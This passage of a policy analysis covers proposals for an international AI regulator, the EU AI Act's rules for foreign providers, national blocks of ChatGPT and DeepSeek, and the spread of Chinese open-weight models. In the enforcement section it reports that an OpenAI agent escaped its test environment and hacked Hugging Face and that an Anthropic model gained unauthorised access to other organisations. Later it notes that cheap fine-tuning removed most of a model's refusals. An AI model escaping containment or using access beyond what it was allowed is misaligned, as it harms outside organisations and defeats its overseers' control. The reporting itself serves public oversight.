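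These arguments may make it easier for the United States or China to join, but they give neither country much reason to accept an unfavourable verdict. Decertifying the United States would require every other member to give up American models. Few governments would agree to that, so the threat would not be very credible.

The alternatives also have problems. International inspectors on the IAEA model would need to enter the companies, and would report violations to the UN Security Council, where the authors expect politics and delay. A club of allies could start sooner and share secrets more easily, but other countries would have less reason to see its standards as legitimate. It would probably also start without one of the two leading AI powers, much as in the second row of the table above.

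### Proposals since 2023

The paper proposed that governments start the process at a global summit planned for late 2023 and agree on the regime's structure within six months of the summit. It cited as a precedent the Chicago Convention, which 52 governments negotiated in about a month. The summit took place in Britain that November and produced a declaration but no such organisation.

One of the twelve, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, later co-led a report with the Chinese researcher Zeng Yi for the World Internet Conference, a China-based body. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) calls for a system centred on the United Nations, whereas the 2023 proposal left open whether the IAIO should be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a public-private partnership. The 2025 report also opposes export controls,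 one of the two trade measures on which the IAIO would rely, arguing that they haven't effectively stopped AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. It also notes that China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

Other recent writers doubt that any strong global body is currently feasible. According to Schwab and colleagues, a 2026 analysis from Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that meaningful coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only if it builds on existing institutions. The analyst Anton Leicht argues that international instruments can't bind a US government that regards control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. He thinks countries without leading developers should focus on how people and organisations use AI within their borders.

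The September 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. Governments would have to agree on a few prohibitions instead of a whole system of oversight. Schwab and colleagues found that national law offers little basis for such an agreement, because existing bans rarely cover the gravest dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

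The market-access part of the IAIO plan has lasted better than the idea of a central certifier. In a 2026 paper, also cited by Schwab and colleagues, Hodes argues that if several sizeable economies align their requirements for AI systems entering their markets, they will shape developers' incentives everywhere. They could do this without a new organisation, provided their governments want similar things.

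### How far have national rules converged?

Trager, Kreps, Harack and their co-authors proposed the IAIO knowing that AI had no standards comparable to ICAO's. They proposed that certification begin once governments had agreed on minimum standards. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary by those three, says that even a very partial agreement among a few major players would be enough to begin.

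Schwab and colleagues' study of twenty "AI middle powers" gives a useful measure of how close governments are to such a scheme. These powers, which include Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the EU, host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers. The researchers read laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills up to July 2026 and found 382 relevant provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting or monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents.

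The twenty jurisdictions mostly address the same subjects. Eleven cover all four areas, and only South Africa covers none. But only 85 of the provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of those, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

Few of the rules on testing bind the companies that build AI models. Of 136 provisions, six are binding, and only four of those require a test or audit. Two of the four apply to model developers, one in the EU AI Act and the other in South Korea's 2025 Framework Act. (The paper is inconsistent about Korea, since its abstract says no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty.) Most of the provisions name a type of test but set no standard for passing it. An IAIO assessor could therefore confirm that a country required testing, but not that the tests would catch a dangerous model.

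Governments also disagree about which models to regulate. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but falls outside South Korea's class of high-performance models, which is defined by a compute threshold and two other conditions. Numerical thresholds are easier to bring closer together than the written descriptions of the technology that fifteen of the other jurisdictions rely on.

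The IAIO would also assess the ability to enforce the rules, which is rarer still. Eleven of the twenty have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models that companies choose to submit but can't order companies to change them.

The study covers only what is written in documents, and practice can be stricter. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The study's categories also draw partly on the EU AI Act, which helps the EU score well. The study leaves out the United States and China, where companies build the most capable models and a common standard would matter most.

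A country without frontier developers might also qualify for an IAIO certificate without strict testing laws if it licensed its large data centres and enforced the import ban. But to enforce the ban, it would need a legal definition of the banned models, and three-quarters of the binding instruments in the study contain no such definition.

Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would impose much stronger duties on providers, but none has passed. For now, the EU is the only one of the twenty with binding rules across the whole economy in all four areas, and its AI Office can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

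## What does the EU require of AI providers based elsewhere?

A company that offers AI in the EU must follow the EU AI Act, wherever it is based. Under Article 2, the Act applies to any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether or not it charges for it. A chatbot that runs on servers in Singapore falls under the Act if its provider offers it to people in Spain.

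Article 2 also applies to some firms that sell nothing in the EU. Suppose a bank in Vienna sends job applications to a contractor in Serbia, which uses software to rank the applicants and sends back a list. The software never enters the EU, but the bank uses its output there, so the contractor and the software's provider both have duties under the Act. Without this rule, firms could avoid the Act by moving the work across a border. The rule is hard to enforce because the authorities may never learn that a foreign system produced the list.

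The Act does not apply to AI for military, defence or national security purposes, and it generally exempts research and testing that a provider does before releasing a product.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model carries systemic risk, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The risks include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

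The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems. These are either part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or intended for use in one of eight sensitive areas, such as education or hiring. The provider must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and sign a declaration that it does. Some systems inside products also need a certificate from an independent testing body.

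### The authorised representative

EU officials can't search an office in another country or summon its managers. EU law therefore often requires a foreign firm to appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU that answers to the authorities on its behalf. Paul Friedl, writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing in 2025, found this duty in EU laws on data protection, online platforms and medical devices, among others. Article 22 of the AI Act imposes it on foreign providers of high-risk systems, and Article 54 on foreign providers of general-purpose models.

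Article 54, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full, requires a written mandate before the model goes on the market. The mandate must empower the representative to do four things:

- check that the provider has written the technical documentation and met its other duties for the model;
- keep a copy of the documentation ready for the authorities for ten years after the model's release, along with the provider's contact details;
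- give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, the information it needs to judge whether the provider complies;
- cooperate in any action the authorities take over the model, including when another firm has built it into a product.

The authorities may also write to the representative instead of the provider about any compliance question. Under Article 22, the representative for a high-risk system has much the same tasks, with a few additions such as making sure the system is in an EU database. An EU firm that imports such a system must also check that the provider has a representative. A foreign provider that sells a hosted service directly to its users has no importer, so nobody makes that check.

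A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must end the mandate and immediately tell the authorities why, which for general-purpose models means telling the AI Office. This duty could reveal faults that officials would never have found themselves. But the provider chooses and pays the representative, which has an incentive to ask few questions because resigning would lose it a client and might frighten off others. The representative may also know too little to judge, since a proper check can require a wide range of internal documents that a developer would rather not share.

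For high-risk systems, the Act partly corrects this incentive by making representatives themselves liable to fines, as Friedl notes. Article 101, which sets the fines for general-purpose models, covers only providers.

### The open-source exemption

A provider needs no representative for a general-purpose model that it releases under a free and open-source licence, unless the model carries systemic risk. The provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let people use, change and share the model. An open-weight model whose licence forbids any of these doesn't qualify.

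Open-source developers are also exempt from writing technical documentation, as CSIS's *DeepSeek* explains, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The AI Office may therefore have to enforce these two duties against a company with no address in the EU.

Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so the line between ordinary models and those with systemic risk matters a great deal to them. 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site known in English as Huxiu, puts that line at 70 billion parameters, which are the individual numbers that make up the weights. But the Act's presumption depends on compute. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations in training is

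6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold.

DeepSeek's V3 model was further below the threshold. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. V3 was the basis for R1, which made the company famous in January 2025. DeepSeek's success led EU policymakers to consider changing the threshold, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. The Commission can already classify a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable, but it has to show this for each model.

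### From release to withdrawal

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity, backed by fines. Tavik, a company invented here to illustrate them, is based in a country with no AI law. It has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and wants to offer it in Europe as a hosted service.

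1. Tavik tells the Commission that the model has crossed the threshold. It has two weeks to do so from the time it knows.
2. It appoints a representative in Dublin, who checks its documents.
3. It releases the model. It needs no permit, and the AI Office may not have looked at the model at all.
4. A few months later, criminals use the model to break into a hospital's computers. Tavik reports the incident, and the AI Office demands its test results and safety documents under Article 91.
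5. The answers leave doubts, so the AI Office evaluates the model itself under Article 92. It can bring in independent experts and demand access through a programming interface or to the source code.
6. The evaluation finds that the model's safeguards are easy to get around. The AI Office may then open a "structured dialogue", in which Tavik can offer to fix them. If the offer is good enough, the Commission can make it legally binding and close the matter.
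7. If it isn't, the Commission can use Article 93 to order Tavik to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

The Commission can also fine Tavik up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to firms with a turnover below €500 million, so the maximum is proportionally much higher for small firms. If Tavik turned over €100 million, it could be fined up to 15 per cent of its turnover. Article 101 sets the same maximum for ignoring a request for information or refusing access to a model, although Christoph gives a lower one for these offences, 1 per cent or €7.5 million.

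Some models are not yet subject to these powers. According to WSGR, an American law firm, providers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, mostly changed the AI Act's timetable. It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in the sensitive areas by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for systems inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. The postponed rules include the Article 22 duty to appoint a representative, so a foreign maker of hiring software needs no representative under the Act until December 2027 unless it also provides a general-purpose model.

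The Omnibus did not change the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. It added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The draft that Christoph described in May 2026 would have made the AI Office the only supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A foreign chatbot provider would then deal with one authority instead of up to 27 national ones.

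### The first uses of the powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU. The office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

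These details come from Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which draws on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology. She said the copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal questions. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and the company risks a fine if it still doesn't answer.

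Virkkunen also said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. Companies have a similar reason to sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's requirements. The Commission has promised to trust signatories more and ask companies that don't sign for more information. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI had signed by May 2026, but Meta had not.

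The first hard case involves two American companies. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that acts on computers by itself) escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had volunteered documents, but that the AI Office had found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

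Unnamed people told Bloomberg that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

The two companies may have a good defence, because both incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the two answers Euronews received. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, said the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official said it becomes enforceable once a model has escaped and affected the EU market, as happened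 with Hugging Face.

The exemption covers work a provider does before release, so Scannell's reading seems more natural for a model that nobody outside the company had used. It is weaker for a model that was already on sale when the company retested it. The incidents also show a limit of any market-access condition, since keeping a model off the EU market would not stop an agent in an American laboratory from hacking a company with European customers.

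On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission has not announced any such order, or any fine, under these powers.

It is less clear whether the AI Office could support such an order with its own evidence. In spring 2026 only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, gave about the same number in October. Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In November it and other groups complained in an open letter that the Act's strictest duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to check claims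 about compute and test results. The EU already has some capacity to do so. By September its cybersecurity agency had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

### Chinese developers

The AI Office has been closely monitoring DeepSeek for risks of government surveillance, military use and criminal misuse, according to an internal document described in MLex's *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks*. European officials told CSIS that DeepSeek's success might tempt other companies to neglect safety to release similar models quickly.

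It is not publicly known whether any Chinese company has received a formal request, but some could well have. Virkkunen said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and Cornelißen reports that they went mainly to firms not yet in informal contact with the AI Office.

Chinese developers have also stayed out of the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content. About 190 organisations had signed it by August 2026, including the main American developers, but the only Chinese company among them was Lenovo, a computer maker. The article on Huxiu suggests that if Chinese developers commit to EU rules, they may run into China's own limits on sending advanced models abroad, but if they don't, they face higher compliance costs in Europe and have no say in how the rules develop. The labelling duties are binding whether or not they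 sign the code.

Some of the worries about DeepSeek concern the Chinese state. The AI Act gives the Commission little power to address these, because the Commission can require a company to reduce its model's risks but can't require China to change its surveillance laws.

### Providers with nothing in the EU

A representative gives the authorities someone to contact, but no property to seize. If a provider has no office, bank account or other property in the EU, the Commission would have to collect a fine abroad, and courts generally won't enforce another government's regulatory penalties. A provider that never appoints a representative is even harder to deal with.

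The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required many foreign firms to appoint a representative in the EU since 2018. In 2021 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Locatefamily.com, a website that published people's addresses and phone numbers, €525,000 for not having one. Without one, people who wanted their details removed had nobody in the EU to contact.

Clearview AI's case is more discouraging. The American company built a face-recognition database from photographs it had collected on the internet. In 2022 the authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million, and Italy also ordered it to appoint a representative. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not shown that it was complying. When the Dutch authority imposed another €30.5 million in 2024, Clearview's chief legal officer called the decision unenforceable, since the company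 had no office or customers in the EU. The Dutch authority said it would look into holding the company's directors personally responsible.

Clearview could ignore these decisions because it had no European business to lose. An AI provider with many paying customers in the EU has more at stake, even if all its property is elsewhere. European companies would be reluctant to keep buying a service that the Commission had ordered off the market, and the provider's directors may want to travel to Europe or raise money there. Providers of free services and small firms that earn almost nothing in the EU are harder to enforce against. Articles 91 to 93 apply to the provider and don't let the AI Office order internet companies to cut off a service. A government would need another legal basis to block it, as some data-protection authorities have found for AI apps.

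### Comparison with foreign airlines

The nearest equivalent in aviation is EASA's authorisation of foreign airlines, under which EASA also assesses each firm individually. But EASA assesses an airline before its first flight, while a foreign AI provider can release its model as soon as it has appointed a representative and completed its own paperwork. The AI Office might not examine the model until something has gone wrong.

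The AI Act's conditions also don't depend on who supervises the provider at home. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but a Californian company must still meet the same conditions as Tavik, whose country has no AI law. EASA's authorisations work the same way, but in aviation the Commission can also ban all of a country's airlines. It has no such power over a country's AI providers.

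This means that a careful developer is not shut out of the EU because its home country has weak oversight, as a careful airline in Nepal is. It also means that the AI Office has to check every provider itself, and keep checking. But few countries have an AI regulator with the power to order a developer to change a model, so for now the EU loses little by not relying on home regulators.

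## Can a country block a foreign AI service?

A government can block most people's access to a foreign AI service within days if the company that runs it cooperates. If the company refuses, the government has to work through the firms that connect the service to its users, each of which controls only part of the access. This applies only to hosted services, because a model that people have downloaded has no operator for the government to order.

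### Who can refuse access

| Who refuses | What this can stop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | Nearly all use from the country, including by existing users | A few users who get round the block |
| App stores | New downloads of the app | The website, and apps already on people's phones |
| Internet providers | The website and the installed app | Other companies' products built on the same model, and some users who get round the block |
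| Payment firms | Paid subscriptions | Free services |
| Employers, including governments | Use on work devices and networks | Everything people do on their own devices |

Blocking a chatbot doesn't remove its model from other products. While ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy in 2023, programmers there could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*).

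Restrictions through app stores and payment firms work less well against some services than others. DeepSeek's chatbot is free and requires no credit card, so cutting off payments would not block it. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) describes Microsoft research showing that the chatbot also comes preinstalled on Chinese phones in several regions, including some Huawei phones. Apple and Google do not control what comes installed on those phones.

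When an AI company refuses to cooperate, internet providers are the most useful to a government, but the government needs a law that lets it order them to block the service. The Italian, Korean and German regulators in the cases below dealt only with the AI company or the app stores.

### Italy and ChatGPT, 2023

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which lets privacy regulators limit or ban a company's use of personal data. The Garante objected that OpenAI told people too little about how it used their data, had no valid legal basis for training on that data, and did too little to keep children from using ChatGPT. It also objected to false statements in ChatGPT's answers.

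The order didn't require anyone to block a website. But OpenAI could hardly run user accounts without processing personal data, so it shut out Italian users itself and told the Garante it would cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Garante then promised to suspend the order if OpenAI made a list of changes by 30 April, according to its *ChatGPT* press release.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April. By then, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023), OpenAI had published a page for users and non-users explaining what personal data it used for training. It had also given people a way to keep their data out of training. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for its earlier practices, and it appealed.

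Two studies measured how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected software developers, which also gives a rough idea of how well the ban held. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in Italy, France and Portugal, from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it. During the ban, the Italian users' coding activity fell by 6.4 per cent compared with that of the French and Portuguese users. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied about 36,000 users, but only for the first four working days of the ban. They found no systematic change in the overall output of experienced developers, while less experienced ones were briefly more active.

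The longer study is more informative, because four days before Easter is a short time to see an effect on software projects. But it covers only one affected country, and its figure would also include the effect of anything else that happened to Italian programmers that April. If the figure is roughly right, the block stopped many of the people best able to get round it, though Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative evidence that some people in Italy got round it quickly.

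The 6.4 per cent is also a loss that Italy imposed on itself. When a country bans an airline, its travellers can usually fly with others. Italians had other chatbots too, but in April 2023 these were only weeks old.

### Italy and DeepSeek, 2025

On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. The company answered the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had no plans to, and had removed its app from the Italian app stores. It also claimed that the GDPR didn't apply to it.

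The Garante checked on 30 January and found that the app was gone, but that the website still worked and registered users could log in. DeepSeek was therefore offering a service to people in Italy, which is enough for the GDPR to apply. The Garante ordered it the same day to stop processing their data, under the same article as in 2023. The violations listed in the order, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), include a privacy policy available only in English, storage of data in China in breach of the GDPR's security rules, and the lack of an EU representative. Disobeying the order can lead to criminal penalties as well as fines.

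A year later the ban was still in force, though DeepSeek had made some changes. In February 2025 it added a section for European users to its privacy policy, and on 28 May it appointed a representative in Vienna, a week after Greece's regulator ordered it to. Christakis and Raj conclude that regulators may get faster results from demands that are specific and easy to check. They may be right, but appointing a representative is also one of the easiest demands for a company to meet.

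### South Korea and DeepSeek, 2025

DeepSeek launched in South Korea on 15 January 2025. By the end of the month it had about 1.2 million users there, more than any chatbot except ChatGPT, according to an estimate in The Express Tribune's *South Korea halts new downloads of DeepSeek over privacy concerns*. The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, wrote to the company on 31 January. It soon found that DeepSeek was sending what Koreans typed into the chatbot, without their consent, to a subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

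The commission recommended that DeepSeek suspend its service while it fixed the problems, and the company "accepted", according to Fortune (2025). The apps were removed from the Korean stores on 15 February. The Korea Times (2025) reported that this was apparently the first time DeepSeek had voluntarily suspended its service anywhere. But the suspension covered only new downloads, so people who already had the app or used the website could keep using the service.

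Over the next two months DeepSeek let users keep their text out of AI training, wrote a privacy policy in Korean, introduced age checks and stopped sending users' text to the ByteDance subsidiary. On 24 April the commission published its findings and recommended further corrections. A company that accepts such recommendations within ten days must follow them as if they were a formal order (Radio Free Asia, *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas*, 2025). DeepSeek accepted, and its app returned on 28 April, just over ten weeks after it had left.

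The commission let the app return before verifying that the text already sent to ByteDance's subsidiary had been deleted, according to an official cited in The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. DeepSeek had to report on its compliance within 60 days, and the commission planned to inspect it at least twice a year.

### Germany's request to Apple and Google

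A German regulator tried to block DeepSeek through the app stores. On 6 May 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from the German stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for such transfers. DeepSeek did none of these, and on 27 June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The two companies then had to review the notice and decide whether to block the app (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025).

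Google said it was reviewing the notice, Reuters reported (Ersen and Murray, 2025, *Germany*). The commissioner's office had not set a precise deadline. In January 2026, both stores still offered DeepSeek in Germany.

The commissioner's legal argument, which relied on the GDPR's rules for transferring data out of the EU, was also disputable. Christakis argues that these rules don't cover a foreign company that collects data directly from its users, and he cites guidelines from the EU's own privacy regulators. DeepSeek would still have to obey the rest of the GDPR. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* adds that such notices leave Apple and Google to decide difficult privacy disputes, and that an app could be illegal in one EU country and acceptable in another.

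Apple and Google didn't remove DeepSeek's app without the company's consent in any of these three countries. DeepSeek withdrew the app itself in Italy and agreed to its removal in Korea. App stores seem to be AI's closest equivalent to airports, but an airport has to turn away a banned airline, while the stores were free to ignore Berlin's notice.

### Government devices and employers

Many more governments have kept DeepSeek off their own computers and phones. A government can do this without anyone else's cooperation because it is acting as an employer.

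On 24 January 2025, the US Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek. Four days later, the Pentagon blocked the service on its main unclassified network, after staff had been using it for about two days. NASA, the House of Representatives and states including Texas, New York and Virginia followed. A bill introduced that February to remove DeepSeek from all federal devices had not passed by January 2026.

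Australia, Belgium and the Netherlands announced bans on DeepSeek for government staff in February 2025. Canada restricted the chatbot on the devices of many federal departments that month, and Japan limited its use in ministries. Denmark's parliament banned it from work devices in March. The Czech government banned it in state administration after a warning from the national cybersecurity agency. India's finance ministry told its staff to avoid all AI tools on office devices, and named both ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

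Private employers often followed their governments. Samsung and LG in South Korea, Toyota and SoftBank in Japan, and Telstra and Optus in Australia all restricted or banned DeepSeek at work.

Bans on using DeepSeek on civil servants' work devices protect official and commercial secrets, but they don't protect the public, who can still use the app at home. They also put little pressure on DeepSeek, because those devices are a small part of the market for a consumer chatbot. The company often had no obvious way to get a ban lifted. The Czech warning, for example, cited China's National Intelligence Law, which DeepSeek can't change.

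### How much did the bans reduce use?

DeepSeek's market share has stayed low in North America and Europe, which Christakis and Raj attribute partly to the bans and warnings. Microsoft estimates DeepSeek's share at 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus, 43 per cent in Russia and between 11 and 18 per cent in parts of Africa.

That comparison is weak evidence that the bans worked. In some of the countries where DeepSeek does best, American AI companies face restrictions or don't offer their services, and a free chatbot appeals to people in poorer countries. Western users had good alternatives and might have ignored DeepSeek even without the bans.

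DeepSeek's early popularity also faded where it was not banned. In China, average monthly downloads fell by more than 72 per cent from about 81 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate*. A similar fall in Italy or Korea would therefore not show that the restrictions caused it. A fair test would compare use in Italy with use in similar countries that did not restrict the service, as the studies of the ChatGPT ban did for programmers.

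### Comparison with airline bans

Refusing access led to substantial changes within weeks in two of these cases, ChatGPT in Italy and DeepSeek in Korea. Mexico needed nearly 28 months to regain its aviation rating, and Kyrgyzstan's airlines waited almost twenty years. The AI companies had an easier task because they only had to change their own services, while Mexico had to amend its law and improve its regulator.

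Italy and South Korea are both small markets, each with less than 1 per cent of the world's population. DeepSeek had 1.2 million users in Korea, compared with 81 million monthly downloads in China, and the Korean users paid nothing for the chatbot. Still, the head of the Korean commission said that DeepSeek "considers the Korean market important", The Asia Business Daily reported. OpenAI risked losing more than the Italian market, because the GDPR applies across the EU and other regulators could have issued the same order.

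Christakis and Raj argue that DeepSeek satisfied Korea but not Italy or Germany mainly because Korea had more leverage. The Korean regulator had already ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data, so its threats were credible. They also suggest that DeepSeek, with fewer than 200 employees, may have been overwhelmed by a dozen investigations at once.

The difficulty of complying probably mattered as well. Korea let DeepSeek keep sending personal data to three companies in China and one in the United States, as long as it told users and let them refuse. Berlin wanted proof that Germans' data was as safe in China as in the EU, which DeepSeek may have been unable to provide. By the earlier formula, reform can be worthwhile even for a small market if it is easy enough.

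The regulators relied on privacy law, and the bans on government devices were based mostly on security. None of these measures relied on a rating of how well the provider's home country oversees AI. Berlin's case came closest to judging a country, because the EU can formally recognise another country's data protection as adequate and has never done so for China. But an adequacy decision concerns personal data, so it would not help a government that wanted to block a chatbot because nobody in the provider's home country had checked whether it could help someone build a weapon.

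## Can a country keep out a model that anyone can download?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, no country can reliably keep the model out. A government can still make it hard for domestic companies to use the model openly, because they mostly get it through repositories, cloud hosts and software suppliers that must obey the country's laws. But this does little to stop a criminal abroad from using it against targets there.

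### After the weights are published

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model so far, and developers anywhere could use, copy, modify and distribute it (Feng, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, 2026).

Anyone who has downloaded a model can post a copy on another website. They can also fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) and rename the result. Alibaba's developers count more than 300,000 models built on its Qwen family, according to a Chinese state newspaper article, *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026).

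Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. The newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, originally refused about 95 per cent of harmful requests. Retraining it for an estimated $4,400 cut the refusal rate to between 3 and 6 per cent, according to a congressional report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

If a company runs the model on its own servers, or rents it from a host in its own country, its users' data doesn't have to go abroad. This removes one of the main grounds on which privacy regulators have acted against DeepSeek's app. Italy's order against DeepSeek doesn't prevent an Italian company from running DeepSeek's weights on a server in Milan.

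### How far Chinese models have spread

Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, the largest repository of open models, and now account for 41 per cent of the total, according to the platform's spring 2026 figures, reported by 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. Qwen alone had more than 3 billion downloads in the six months to August 2026, according to Zhang, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's.

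Downloads are a poor measure of use. Automated systems may download the same model thousands of times, and a company may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it. Traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can use many companies' models, is a better measure. In the week ending 22 November 2026, Chinese models processed about 111 trillion of the site's 210 trillion tokens, or 53 per cent, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). But OpenRouter attracts programmers who compare prices, and its figures leave out people who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and companies that run models on their own servers.

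A joint report by two committees of the US House of Representatives, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published on 20 November, examined the use of Chinese models at three American companies: Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Airbnb uses one version of Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another to summarise about 250,000 customer-support cases and calls. DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 on running each of 25 Chinese model families, the threshold it set for counting a model family as in real use.

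Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to any Chinese developer and had no contract with one, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A government that looked for Chinese models in payment records or trade statistics would therefore have missed both companies.

The federal government has used them too. One of its websites used Qwen to let people search proposed regulations, as AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) noted.

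### One model's path to American customers

Composer 2, the main AI model in Cursor, shows how a foreign model can reach customers under a domestic name. It began as Kimi K2.5, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot. Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, under what Moonshot called "an authorized commercial partnership" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Anysphere then trained the model further, mainly on code. An employee said the Chinese base accounted for roughly a quarter of the model's pretraining, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026).

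Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 without naming Kimi, the Moonshot model it was built on. Kimi's role became public only after an outside developer identified it, and Moonshot confirmed it the next day. A Cursor co-founder called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. By then, programmers could already have used Composer 2 to write code for their own products.

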